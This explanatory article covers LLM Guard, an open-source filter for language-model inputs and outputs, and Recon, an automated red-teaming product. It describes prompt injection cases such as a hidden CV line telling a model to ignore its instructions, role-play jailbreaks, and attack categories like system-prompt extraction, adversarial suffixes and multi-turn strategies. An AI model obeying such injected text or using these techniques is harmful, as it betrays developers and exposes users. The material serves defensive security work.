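# LLM Guard and Recon: Protect AI's tools for securing applications built on language models

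## How Protect AI acquired the two tools, 2023 to 2024

LLM Guard is a free, open-source Python library that checks the text going into and coming out of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Recon was a commercial product that automatically attacked software built on such models to find weaknesses. The Seattle security company Protect AI acquired both in 2024 by buying the start-ups behind them, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. As of December 2026, anyone can still install LLM Guard, though its owner no longer maintains it, and Palo Alto Networks offers the kind of testing Recon did as part of Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform.

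### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Both tools are meant for LLM applications, which send text to a language model and use the reply. Examples include support chatbots and programs that summarise contracts. In September 2022 the software developer Simon Willison described how little such an application needs. The developer writes one fixed line, "Translate the following text from English to Spanish", and the program adds whatever the user types. The model receives both as a single piece of text and returns the user's text in Spanish.

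Joining the two texts creates the weakness. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. That process doesn't separate commands from material to work on. Older software has had similar faults, but engineers could repair them. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from reading the input as a command. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), describes an earlier case, in which callers could control the telephone network by whistling into the handset until a redesign moved the control signals to a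 separate channel from the voices. LLMs have no such separate channel, and David C thinks it quite possible that they will never be as well protected as databases are now.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by using text from an untrusted source to make an application's model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks an LLM to score each CV against the job requirements. One applicant uses a hidden line in their CV to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. Security specialists call this an indirect injection because the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes the CV that it later processes.

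A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training forbids. For example, if a chatbot refuses to write an insulting poem about a colleague, the user might ask it to play a rude pirate who recites poems about colleagues. There is no developer's instruction to override here, and no third party's text. Under Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires a program that joins trusted and untrusted text, so the pirate request is not prompt injection.

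Many people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained, and detection software tends to blur them too. LLM Guard at first had a separate check for jailbreaks, but its developers removed it on 2 September 2023 because, according to Protect AI's *Changelog*, it did the same job as the prompt injection check. The distinction is still useful to someone building an application. A model with perfect safety training might well approve the applicant's CV, since safety training does not forbid approving a CV.

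### A filter on every request, a test before release

One response is to add a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks, alters or flags its inputs or outputs. LLM Guard is a collection of such checks that run on every request while the application is in use. Another response is red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, ideally before the public can reach it. Microsoft (2025), which formed its AI red team in 2018, calls red teaming the first step in identifying potential harms. Recon did automated red teaming, in which software sends the attacks and evaluates the replies.

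A team might want both because each has gaps that the other can partly cover. A test before release gives developers a list of faults while they can still change the design, for instance by taking away a chatbot's access to customer records. But it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include and the version tested. Repeating the test may also give a different result, because an attack that fails once can work the next time. Ankita Kumari, a co-founder of the start-up that built Recon, pointed out in Inc42's *Former MPL Executives’ Startup SydeLabs Bags $2.5 Mn To Safeguard AI Adoption* (2024) that an AI system can answer the same question differently each time.

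A filter runs continuously, so it also checks attacks that no tester tried. However, it adds some delay to each request and sometimes blocks a harmless message. Attackers can reword their text until it passes. David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack, and advises buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He places more emphasis on ordinary, non-LLM code that limits what the application can do, whatever the model produces. In his view, a guardrail lowers the risk and a red-teaming scan helps show how much remains, but neither removes the cause.

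### Laiyer AI and LLM Guard

Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk founded Laiyer AI, which FinSMEs places in Berlin. They started LLM Guard in the summer of 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates its code repository to 27 July, and the first numbered release followed on 7 August. The library was meant to address the security risks and lack of control that made companies hesitate to adopt LLMs. Yaremchuk told Help Net Security that they aimed to make it "the market's preferred open-source security toolkit" (*LLM Guard*, 2023).

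The library's prompt injection check at first relied on models that other people had trained. In November 2023 Laiyer released its own, a small classifier that sorts text into "injection" and "no injection", on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Laiyer AI's *Announcing LLM Guard 0.3.3 Release* explains that the founders did this because they had seen no concerted open-source effort to keep such a detector up to date with new attacks. People could also use the model without LLM Guard, which matters when interpreting the download figures below.

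Protect AI (2024) announced on 31 January 2024 that it had bought the company. It did not disclose the price, and GeekWire reported that the deal brought in two new employees.

Protect AI, founded in 2022, had until then concentrated on how companies build and obtain models. Its main commercial product, Radar, gave customers an inventory of the models and components they were using. Guardian, launched a week earlier, scanned model files for malicious code before a customer's employees could download them. According to Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024), Protect AI's researchers had found 3,354 models with malicious code on Hugging Face since the previous August, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. But a model free of malware can still act on a line of text hidden in an applicant's CV. Scanning the model file does not prevent this, and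 LLM Guard filled that gap.

Protect AI had already taken over Rebuff, an open-source prompt injection detector, in July 2023. Rebuff combined simple rules, a second LLM, a database of known attacks and planted marker words that reveal a leak. LLM Guard could detect injections too, but it could also remove personal data from prompts, catch toxic language and check a model's replies for malicious links, so it gave Protect AI a broader filter than Rebuff.

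Daryan Dehghanpisheh, Protect AI's president, told VentureBeat that the company remained committed to keeping the core of LLM Guard open source. He said it would also develop a paid version with better performance and extra features for large companies. Protect AI had already taken this approach with ModelScan, the free scanner on which it built Guardian.

That commitment covered openness but not maintenance. The permissive MIT licence still applied when the repository became read-only in July 2026, as Ben (2026) points out in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for the competing vendor Grepture. Anyone may still use and change the code, but they have to fix it themselves.

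### What the 2.5 million downloads counted

In the subheading of its January 2024 press release, Protect AI attributed the downloads of Laiyer's models to the open-source tool, giving a figure of more than 2.5 million a month. The body of the release lists 2.5 million downloads of the models on Hugging Face in 30 days and over 13,000 downloads of the library, or roughly 190 model downloads for every library download. SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI acquires Laiyer AI to strengthen large language model security* (2024) reported the two figures separately.

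The 2.5 million model downloads are a count of file requests, not users. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in each model's folder, usually a small configuration file, as a download. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching the file. The count happens on the server and uses no information about the user, so the site can't distinguish a thousand people from one program that makes a thousand requests.

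Programs request models repeatedly. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a Hugging Face staff member confirmed that loading a model with the standard command raises the counter. If a company runs one application on ten servers, restarts each of them daily, and every restart sends a request to Hugging Face, that company accounts for 300 downloads in 30 days. With LLM Guard the number may be several times higher, because different checks in the library use different models, and from mid-November 2023 Laiyer hosted converted copies of models for the library to load. Neither the press release nor SiliconANGLE breaks down the 2.5 million downloads by model.

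Some of the traffic probably had nothing to do with LLM Guard. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building LLM applications, has an optional component that looks for prompt injections. Yaremchuk's *Update prompt injection model*, a change to LangChain's code, put Laiyer's model into the walkthrough for this component, and LangChain's *Hugging Face prompt injection identification* later described the model as the default. The walkthrough loads the model directly from Hugging Face and tests it on a harmless attack, an order to forget all instructions and always answer "LOL". A developer who followed these steps added to Laiyer's total without installing LLM Guard.

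LangChain's documentation shows only that Laiyer's model was the default in that one experimental component, which developers had to add to their applications themselves. The press release described LLM Guard more broadly, as the "default security scanner for Langchain".

Download counts can also understate use, because a company that keeps its own copy of a model may register one download and then check millions of messages with it. The 2.5 million downloads are therefore evidence that software was requesting Laiyer's models very often, but of little else. The 13,000 downloads are a better guide to interest in LLM Guard itself, although automated systems often reinstall the same library many times.

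### SydeLabs, SydeBox and Recon

By May 2024 Protect AI listed LLM Guard among its products, alongside Radar, Guardian, Sightline (a vulnerability database) and huntr (a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software). Sightline came with some red-teaming scripts for known vulnerabilities, but none of the products attacked a customer's own chatbot and reported the failures it found.

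SydeLabs had built one that did. Kumari and Ruchir Patwa had worked together at Mobile Premier League, an Indian gaming company, where she led product management and he looked after security. They saw there that giving customers AI tools brought new threats, and according to Inc42 they founded SydeLabs in January 2024. Protect AI and Inc42 say the company was based in Bangalore, while others say California. Its first product, SydeBox, scanned an AI application before launch and reported the problems in detail so that the application's maker could fix them.

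SydeBox went into beta on 1 March 2024. Within about a month, more than 15 enterprises had used it and found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in more than 50 applications and models, according to VentureBeat's *SydeLabs raises $2.5M seed to develop an intent-based firewall guard for AI*. These included leaks of training data and of the developer's hidden instructions, prompt injections, and ways around safety training. When the beta ended, SydeLabs reported more than 100 AI systems scanned and over 20,000 successful attacks.

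These are SydeLabs' own numbers. Both sets average around 200 per system, which suggests that the "vulnerabilities" of March and the "successful attacks" of the later announcement may be the same thing. If so, the count is a poor measure of how many separate faults there were, since dozens of differently worded attacks can exploit a single weakness. SydeLabs also did not report how many attacks it sent, so the attack success rate (the share of attacks that got the forbidden result) can't be calculated, and 200 successes could mean a very weak application or just a very long test. The figures do support the claim that the product worked on a fair number of real systems and seldom found nothing.

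On 31 July 2024 Protect AI announced that it had bought SydeLabs. The team joined the company and stayed in Bangalore, and SydeBox became Protect AI Recon. Protect AI presented Recon as a way to stress-test and harden language models, for use with Layer, its product for monitoring LLM applications.

SydeLabs also had a filter, SydeGuard, which scored each prompt for signs of attack while an application was running. The announcement did not mention it, perhaps because Protect AI already had LLM Guard for that purpose. The founders had planned to offer SydeBox for free and charge for every prompt SydeGuard checked. Protect AI instead made the testing a commercial product, while the core of its own filter was free.

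## How LLM Guard scans prompts and replies

LLM Guard calls its individual checks scanners. The developer of an application picks input scanners for the prompt and output scanners for the reply. The library returns its findings to the application, which determines what happens next. The library does not contact the model and cannot block anything by itself.

### One request, from prompt to reply

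When a user submits a prompt, LLM Guard runs the input scanners one after another, in the order the developer listed them. Each scanner returns a pass or fail verdict, a risk score, and the text, which it may have altered. The next scanner receives that version of the text. By default, all the scanners run, even if the prompt fails the first one.

The application then reads the verdicts. *Example*, a tutorial from Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for LLM applications, includes a chatbot that checks each message for toxic language, excessive length and prompt injection. If any check fails, the chatbot asks the user to rephrase and doesn't call the model. Otherwise, it sends the model the user's original message, not the text that the scanners returned. This makes no difference here because these three scanners only return verdicts, but in an application that also removed personal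 data, the same code would still send that data to the model.

Blocking on every failure doesn't suit all scanners. Anonymize replaces personal data in a prompt with placeholders, but still marks the prompt as failed. In the LLM Guard integration built by Flowable, which makes business-process software, the process continues with the new text if LLM Guard has rewritten it to remove personal data. The process stops for failures that rewriting can't fix, such as toxicity or prompt injection. A developer who uses such a rule still has to check each scanner's result, because one message can contain both a name and an injection.

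After the model answers, the output scanners receive both the prompt and the reply, so they can compare the two. Langfuse ran three of them on the refusal "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that." The refusal scanner returned the maximum risk score of 1.0, the relevance scanner returned 0.56 and the personal data scanner returned 0. The application again has to decide what to do. It could, for instance, show the reply or ask the model for another.

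Developers must also choose which texts to scan. In the last example of Langfuse's tutorial, a chatbot answers a question about a motor race using a news article, to which Langfuse has added an instruction to advertise a malicious website. The code passed LLM Guard only the harmless question, not the article, so LLM Guard reported no injection. Langfuse nevertheless counted this as a failure of the scanner. An application that reads web pages, emails or CVs needs to scan those as well as the user's message.

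Developers can also run LLM Guard as a separate server so that programs not written in Python can use it. Protect AI's *API* lists default time limits of 10 seconds for scanning a prompt and 30 seconds for scanning a reply. If a scan exceeds its limit, the server returns an error instead of a scan result, and the application has to refuse the request or continue without the check.

### Four ways to check a text

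The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists 15 input scanners and 21 output scanners. Ten names appear in both lists, so there are 26 different names in all. The scanners rely on four main techniques.

Some scanners search for fixed patterns. BanSubstrings looks for words or phrases that the developer has forbidden, Secrets looks for access keys, and InvisibleText looks for characters that people can't see but a model can read. These checks are quick and predictable, but they miss anything written differently from the pattern. According to Protect AI's changelog, BanSubstrings also had a fault until version 0.3.16, in May 2025. When set to remove a phrase, it removed only the first occurrence, so the model still received any others.

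Other scanners use small classifiers, which have learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Toxicity, MaliciousURLs and PromptInjection each use their own model of this kind. Classifiers can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance, but they also wrongly flag some harmless text. Protect AI raised the Gibberish scanner's threshold in May 2024 to reduce these errors.

A few scanners compare meanings. Relevance converts the prompt and the reply into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then measures how close those lists are. BanTopics uses a general model to estimate whether a text concerns a topic the developer names, with no training on that topic. In a Langfuse example for a children's story generator, the developer bans "violence", and the scanner gives the request "war crimes" a score of 0.93 for that topic. A list of forbidden words would have caught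 this request only if it included a word such as "war".

The remaining technique is to check a text's format. The JSON scanner checks whether a reply is valid JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, and can repair it if it isn't. TokenLimit restricts a prompt's length. Protect AI's *Attacks* presents this as a defence against denial of service, in which an attacker tries to overload a system until it stops working for others.

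### Replacing and restoring personal data

Unlike most input scanners, Anonymize has to be paired with an output scanner. Suppose an employee asks a model, "Write a reminder to Marta Lindqvist that her card 4111111111111111 expires in May." The name is invented, and the card number is a standard test number.

The developer first creates a Vault, which stores the original values, and gives it to Anonymize. The scanner finds the name with an entity recogniser, a model trained to mark words that refer to people, and finds the card number by matching a pattern. Protect AI's *Anonymize Scanner* lists other data the scanner can detect, including phone numbers, email addresses, US social security numbers and international bank account numbers. The scanner uses Presidio, Microsoft's open-source library for finding personal data, for much of this work.

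Anonymize replaces the name with `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]` and the card number with a similar placeholder, and saves each placeholder with its original in the Vault. The model receives the request with these placeholders and can still write the reminder, because the task doesn't depend on who the customer is. Its draft begins "Dear `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]`". Deanonymize then looks up each placeholder in the Vault and puts the original back, as Protect AI's *Deanonymize Scanner* explains. The employee sees a letter to Marta Lindqvist, and the company that runs the model never receives her name or card number.

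If the recogniser misses the name, Anonymize replaces only the card number, and the name goes to the model provider. The model uses the name in its draft, and Deanonymize restores the card number. The finished letter is the same as when both are replaced, so the employee has no way of noticing the leak.

How often this happens depends on the text. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of removing personal data from 100 synthetic CVs. They did not test LLM Guard, but they used the same basic methods. Each CV named its owner and a referee, but the system was given only the owner's name in advance. Patterns alone missed the referee's name in all 100 CVs but caught everything else. The three designs with a name recogniser missed nothing. However, the CVs averaged only 523 characters, followed one layout and drew on just five referees' names. Yashwant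 and colleagues expect every design to miss some data in messier, real text.

Recognisers also mistake ordinary words for personal data. In the same project, the recogniser took the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person until the researchers added a list of words to ignore. Anonymize has an `allowed_names` setting for names to leave alone and a `hidden_names` setting for names to always replace. Its default threshold is 0, so it accepts even very uncertain detections. This favours privacy, at the risk of removing words that the model needs.

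Running several copies of LLM Guard to handle more traffic creates a different problem, because the Vault is an object in one process's memory. *LLM Guard Playground*, a demonstration program, avoids this problem by using a single Vault for prompts and replies. The server version also creates one Vault when it starts, but each additional server process has its own. If one process scans the prompt and another scans the reply, the second has no record of Marta Lindqvist, and the employee gets a letter to `[REDACTED_PERSON_1]`. Worse, if the second process has already used that placeholder for another customer, Deanonymize may insert the wrong person's name. The developer has to send the prompt and its reply to the same process or build a shared store. Restarting a process also empties its Vault.

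Scanner order matters here too. The Sensitive output scanner uses Anonymize's detection methods to look for personal data in replies, according to Protect AI's *Sensitive Scanner*. It can catch a model revealing something from a confidential document, but if it runs after Deanonymize, it will also flag the name that Deanonymize just restored.

### The prompt injection classifier

PromptInjection uses a classifier based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft language model that developers often adapt for classifying text. Laiyer AI, and later Protect AI, fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples labelled as injections or normal prompts. The classifier estimates the probability that a text contains an injection, and the scanner fails the text if that probability exceeds the threshold.

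The example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* sets the threshold at 0.5. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, found a threshold of 0.92 built into version 0.3.15 and describe it as fixed. Developers can set their own value, so 0.92 is better understood as the default. A text with a score of 0.7 would fail at 0.5 and pass at 0.92. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

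Gakh and Bahsi found that the scanner's risk score in that version was always 0 or 1. An application that saved these scores could not use them later to test a different threshold, because it no longer had the underlying probabilities. In version 0.3.16, Protect AI changed how the library calculates risk scores and warned that the change could break existing programs.

The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. In full-text matching, the scanner gives it the whole text at once and cuts off anything beyond the limit. An instruction hidden on the third page of a CV would probably escape this check. Sentence matching classifies each sentence separately and uses the highest score. It can catch an instruction on the third page, but a CV with 60 sentences needs 60 classifications, and each could raise a false alarm. Some attacks may also look harmless when each sentence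 is classified alone. Protect AI said it would offer models for longer texts only to customers of Layer, its commercial product.

The first version of the classifier came out in November 2023. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* lists 12 public datasets used to train it, including entries from a prompt-hacking competition and a collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks. About 30% of the training examples were injections and 70% were normal prompts. Each pass through the data took 36,130 steps of eight examples, according to the training log, so there were about 289,000 examples in total.

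LLM Guard switched to version 2 in April 2024. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* puts the new dataset at more than 300,000 prompts, not many more than before. Protect AI used 22 public datasets, added injections based on research papers, security competitions and user feedback, and generated artificial examples to correct faults in version 1. It also removed most of the jailbreaks.

Users had asked for better jailbreak detection, but Protect AI refused because it accepted Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections. It thought jailbreaks needed their own classifier, and that several scanners should check for them in both prompts and replies. A good argument for this is that labelling the rude pirate request as an injection could train the injection classifier to flag role play in general.

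But the decision left a gap in the library's jailbreak detection, which had relied on PromptInjection since Laiyer removed the separate jailbreak check. Although Protect AI told users to expect a jailbreak classifier, the README lists no jailbreak scanner. When Langfuse tried PromptInjection on a well-known role-play jailbreak, the scanner let the prompt through to GPT-4o, which gave the dangerous information requested.

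Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the classifier does not detect jailbreaks, handles only English, and produces false alarms on system prompts, the fixed instructions that a developer gives the model. A company whose customers also write in other languages therefore needs another detector for those languages. The false alarms are unsurprising, since a line such as "Never discuss other companies' products" is an attempt to control the model and is legitimate only because it comes from the developer. Developers should therefore scan the user's text before combining it with their own instructions.

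### What the scans cost in time

Protect AI measured PromptInjection's speed on several rented servers, using an input of length 384. The documentation does not give the unit, but if it is characters, the input was only about 65 words long. The table shows results for two Amazon (AWS) servers, an m5.xlarge with an ordinary processor and a g5.xlarge with a graphics processor (GPU). ONNX is a format in which models often run faster.

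| Set-up | Average time per prompt | "QPS" in the documentation | Prompts per second, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| m5.xlarge | 212.87 ms | 1,803.91 | 4.7 |
| m5.xlarge with ONNX | 104.21 ms | 3,684.92 | 9.6 |
| g5.xlarge GPU | 81.01 ms | 4,739.91 | 12.3 |
| g5.xlarge GPU with ONNX | 7.65 ms | 50,216.67 | 131 |

The QPS figures in the documentation measure units of text per second, not queries per second, which is what QPS usually means. The figure of 1,804 for an m5.xlarge is the input length divided by the seconds taken per prompt (384 / 0.21287). At that speed, the server processes 4.7 prompts per second when it handles them one at a time. A company that read the figure as queries per second would overestimate the server's capacity by a factor of 384.

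The averages are also rough, because each comes from only five runs. For the GPU without ONNX, the published percentiles are consistent with four runs of about 16 ms and one of about 342 ms. The slow run may have been the first, with some preparation included in its time. In steady use, this configuration might be several times faster than its average suggests.

Scanners run in sequence, so their times add up. Anonymize took 177.13 ms on the m5.xlarge with a slightly shorter input of 317. Together, Anonymize and PromptInjection take about 390 ms before the model starts, or 2.6 prompts per second. ONNX reduces the total to about 233 ms, and a GPU with ONNX reduces it to 46 ms, 38 ms of it from Anonymize. Any output scanners add more time after the model finishes.

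The 390 ms that the two scanners take matters more when the model responds quickly. It would add about 4% to the median LLM call of 9,120 ms that Yashwant and colleagues used, but 39% to a call that took one second.

Protect AI's *Best Practices* suggests several ways to save time, including stopping at the first failed scan. This speeds up only the requests that fail, because a harmless prompt still has to pass every scanner. Smaller models are faster but less accurate, and the server version has used lighter ones since April 2024. For replies that appear gradually on screen, Protect AI's *Optimization Strategies* recommends scanning in chunks, although the user may read the beginning before a scanner finds a problem later in the reply.

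Developers can also run some scanners in the background while the model works, or run the slow ones on only a sample of requests. This can be enough to monitor how often a chatbot gives biased replies. It is a poor way to stop prompt injection, because a background check may finish after the model has acted on the attack, and an attacker caught by a sampled check can try again.

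## How Recon tests an application, and its continuation at Palo Alto Networks, 2024 to 2026

Recon, formerly SydeLabs' SydeBox, tested an application from the outside, as a user would, without seeing its code.

### From connection to report

The customer first specified a target for Recon, which could be a bare model or a finished application, as long as it had an endpoint, an address to which other programs can send requests. Protect AI's *Automated Red Teaming Scans of Databricks Mosaic AI Model Serving Endpoints*, a guide for companies that run models on the Databricks cloud platform, describes the set-up. The customer entered the endpoint's address and an access token or similar credentials. If the endpoint was private, Recon supplied a fixed IP address for the customer's network to let through. The customer could also limit the rate of requests to avoid overloading the target, and enter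 details of any content filters so that the scan tested those too.

Recon put each attack into a request template. The default template limited replies to 512 tokens and set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.7. It contained a user message but no system prompt, so a customer who connected Recon to a bare model would learn little about how the model behaved under the developer's instructions. To test that, the customer had to connect Recon to the application's own endpoint.

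The customer then chose between two kinds of scan. The Attack Library scan sent ready-made prompts in up to six categories: prompt injections, jailbreaks, attempts to extract the system prompt, "safety" prompts that sought harmful content, evasion attacks that disguised a request (for instance by encoding it), and adversarial suffixes. These suffixes are strings of characters, often meaningless to a person, that make a model more likely to comply.

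In the Agent scan, an LLM wrote the attacks and adapted them to the target's replies. It could choose its own goals or pursue goals set by the customer. For Protect AI's *GPT-4.1 Assessment*, the testers gave the agent 11 goals involving malicious code, and it got OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to comply with all of them. An agent can find weaknesses that a fixed list of prompts misses, but running the same list on two versions of an application makes them easier to compare.

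Protect AI's guide and its assessments label some replies "compromised" without explaining how Recon decided that an attack had worked. In Palo Alto Networks' current product, judge models classify each attack as successful or failed, according to Palo Alto Networks (2026). Recon probably did something similar, since a scan that required someone to read hundreds of replies by hand would not have been automated in any useful sense.

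A scan took minutes to hours. The report gave a risk score, the success rate in each category, and the prompts and replies behind them. It also mapped the findings to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs (a list of major security risks in LLM applications), MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems) and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. This helps a security team describe its findings in terms that auditors already use. On Recon's product page, *Deploy LLM applications securely, and with confidence*, Protect AI claimed coverage of only six of the ten OWASP risks. Some of the others, such as a compromised component from a supplier, are hard to find by sending prompts.

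### 20,000 vulnerabilities or 450 attacks

The same product page advertised a library of more than 20,000 known vulnerabilities, updated weekly. Yet when Protect AI tested GPT-4.1 with all six categories selected, it described the library as "450+ attack prompts". Protect AI's *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment*, which covers two models Meta released in 2025, uses the same figure.

The Llama 4 results fit the smaller number. Protect AI found about 490 successful attacks across two scans, with success rates of 56.7% and 49%. If both scans used the same number of prompts, each used about 464 (490 / (0.567 + 0.49)).

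Protect AI did not explain why the two figures differ. Each scan may have used a selection from a larger collection, or the 20,000 may have included many variations of the same attacks. The larger figure could also have come from SydeBox's beta, during which SydeLabs reported over 20,000 successful attacks. The 450 figure is more useful for judging how thorough a scan was, because it is roughly how many prompts the target received.

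### What went into the risk score

Recon gave each scan a risk score from 0 to 100. According to Protect AI, the score depended on the attack success rate, the severity of the prompts and the complexity of the techniques. A score below 30 meant low risk, 30 to 60 medium, above 60 and up to 90 high, and above 90 critical. Protect AI did not publish how it weighted the three factors, so customers could not recalculate the score or tell how much each factor had contributed.

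The published results suggest that the attack success rate had the most influence on the score in library scans. Llama 4 Scout scored 58 with a success rate of 56.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 52 with a rate of 49%. GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, scored 41 after 193 attacks succeeded, or about 42% if the scan again used 464 prompts. Severity and complexity either had little effect on these scores or largely cancelled each other out.

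Scores from agent scans have to be read differently. GPT-4.1 scored only 50, or medium risk, in the scan where the agent achieved all 11 goals, so a developer who saw only the rating would not know that the model had failed on every goal. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report*, the current product's agent starts with simple techniques and moves on to more sophisticated ones, and the score depends on how many goals it achieved, how many techniques it needed and how complex they were. If Recon used a similar method, a score of 50 could mean that the agent achieved every goal but needed many techniques, or complex ones, to do so.

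### Opposite rankings of Llama 4

Protect AI concluded that Maverick appeared to be the safer of the two Llama 4 models. The difference in attack success rates is about 36 prompts out of 464. Scout was weakest against jailbreaks, 67.3% of which succeeded, compared with 64.1% of prompt injections. Protect AI first described Maverick as more vulnerable than Scout to prompt injection, but later in the same assessment described it as more resilient.

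Lakera, another company that sells security for LLM applications, ranked the models in the opposite order. Lakera's *Meta Llama 4 Scout Risk Report* gives Scout a risk score of 88.14, and the *Meta Llama 4 Maverick Risk Report* gives Maverick 91.88. Lakera ranked Maverick last of the 14 models it had tested, but the report's heading now puts Maverick 19th, presumably because Lakera has added more models.

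The two companies tested different things. Many of Protect AI's attacks were meant to extract dangerous information, such as how to make drugs. Lakera gives a model a job, such as answering a bank's customers, and tries to make it break its instructions. If the bank's chatbot writes a harmless haiku about chemistry, Lakera counts that as a failure. In three of its five categories, Lakera also hides the attack in material that the model processes, as the applicant did with the CV. None of Recon's six categories was specifically for such indirect attacks.

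| What the attacker tries to do in Lakera's tests | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Extract hidden instructions or data | 55.7 | 84.4 |
| Override instructions directly | 85.0 | 100 |
| Add unwanted content, through processed text | 100 | 100 |
| Override instructions, through processed text | 100 | 100 |
| Make the model refuse legitimate requests, through processed text | 100 | 75.0 |
| Overall score | 88.14 | 91.88 |

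Weights can reverse a ranking too. Lakera describes its overall score as a weighted average, but for both models it equals the plain average of the five categories, so each counts for 20%. If Lakera instead gave 40% to attacks that make a model refuse legitimate requests and 15% to each other category, Scout would score 91.1 and Maverick 87.7. A company whose chatbot has to stay available might prefer those weights, while one with secrets in its system prompt would care more about extraction, where Scout did much better.

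Protect AI also tested Scout together with Llama Guard 4, Meta's own guardrail model, which blocked 66.2% of the attack prompts. At most 33.8% could therefore still succeed, compared with 56.7% for Scout alone, and fewer if Scout refused some of those that got through. The guardrail stopped 84.62% of adversarial suffix attacks but only 36.56% of attempts to extract the system prompt. The lower figure is unsurprising, because Llama Guard looks for harmful content and a request to see a chatbot's instructions usually contains none. Every prompt in the library was an attack, so the test could not measure false positives, and a guardrail that blocked every message would have scored 100%.

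Both companies chose the attacks and the scoring rules, and both profit when a high score makes customers worry about their models. Protect AI ended its GPT-4.1 assessment by recommending filters and inviting readers to book a demonstration of Recon. These incentives don't make the results wrong.

### The sale to Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks is a much larger security company, with revenue of $9.2 billion in the year to July 2025. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 28 April that it had agreed to buy Protect AI, and it introduced Prisma AIRS the same day. The deal closed on 22 July. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became a vice-president responsible for Prisma AIRS.

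Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported a purchase price of $634.5 million for Protect AI in the annual report it filed in August. It paid $607.4 million in cash, and the remaining $27.1 million was the value of stock awards that replaced those held by Protect AI's employees. Neither company had disclosed a price in April. GeekWire's sources put it above $500 million, and Globes' *Palo Alto Networks confirms acquisition of Protect AI* repeated the newspaper's earlier estimate of $650 million to $700 million.

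In its annual report, Palo Alto Networks values Protect AI's existing technology at $70 million and assigns $515.8 million to goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. It attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to the benefits it expected from integrating the technology into its platforms. The report gives no separate value for Recon or LLM Guard.

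### From Recon to AI Red Teaming

In October 2025 Palo Alto Networks released Prisma AIRS 2.0, which included a module called AI Red Teaming. The company's *New Features* (2025) lists three kinds of scan. Two of them, Attack Library and Agent, have the same names as Recon's scans, and the third lets customers run their own prompts.

| | Recon | AI Red Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made attacks | Attack Library scan | Attack Library scan |
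| Attacks that adapt to replies | Agent scan | Agent scan |
| Customer's own prompts | Customer could add attacks to the library | Separate Custom Attack scan |
| Library updates | Weekly | Every two weeks |
| Inputs to the library risk score | Success rate, severity, complexity | Number of successes, severity |
| Frameworks | OWASP, MITRE, NIST, Databricks | OWASP, MITRE, NIST |

Accounts of the acquisition and of Prisma AIRS 2.0 are better evidence that AI Red Teaming came from Recon than the shared names and 0-to-100 scores, since competing products often resemble each other. When the deal closed, Palo Alto Networks (2025) called the integration of Protect AI's technology and team a "cornerstone" of Prisma AIRS and listed red teaming among the combined capabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks introduces Prisma AIRS 2.0, Cortex Cloud 2.0 and AgentiX* (2025) reported that version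 2.0 expanded the platform with Protect AI's technology and introduced the AI Red Teaming module. TechIntelPro's *Palo Alto Networks Launches Prisma AIRS 2.0 for AI Security* says that this release completed Protect AI's integration.

Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) already listed red teaming as part of Prisma AIRS on 28 April, almost three months before the deal closed. Palo Alto Networks may have had its own tool by then, or it may have been describing one it planned to offer. None of these accounts of the release traces the red teaming module's code to Recon. It is well documented that Protect AI's technology went into Prisma AIRS 2.0, and Recon's very likely went into this module, but how much of Recon's code survives is unknown.

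An AI agent can take actions as well as answer, which gives an attacker more to target than a chatbot does. Palo Alto Networks' *Start a Scan* describes tests of whether an agent will misuse its tools or exceed its permissions. The scanner can first send exploratory prompts to find out the target's purpose and tools, which makes the later attacks more specific. It then pursues up to ten goals.

For targets that hold conversations, the scanner can use two strategies that spread an attack over several messages. Crescendo starts with harmless conversation and gradually approaches the forbidden request. GOAT, which has the same name as a method Meta developed to test Llama 4, combines different techniques and adjusts them according to what the target blocks. With these strategies switched on, the scanner runs six parallel attacks per goal, each with up to ten consecutive attempts, so ten goals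 could involve 600 attempts.

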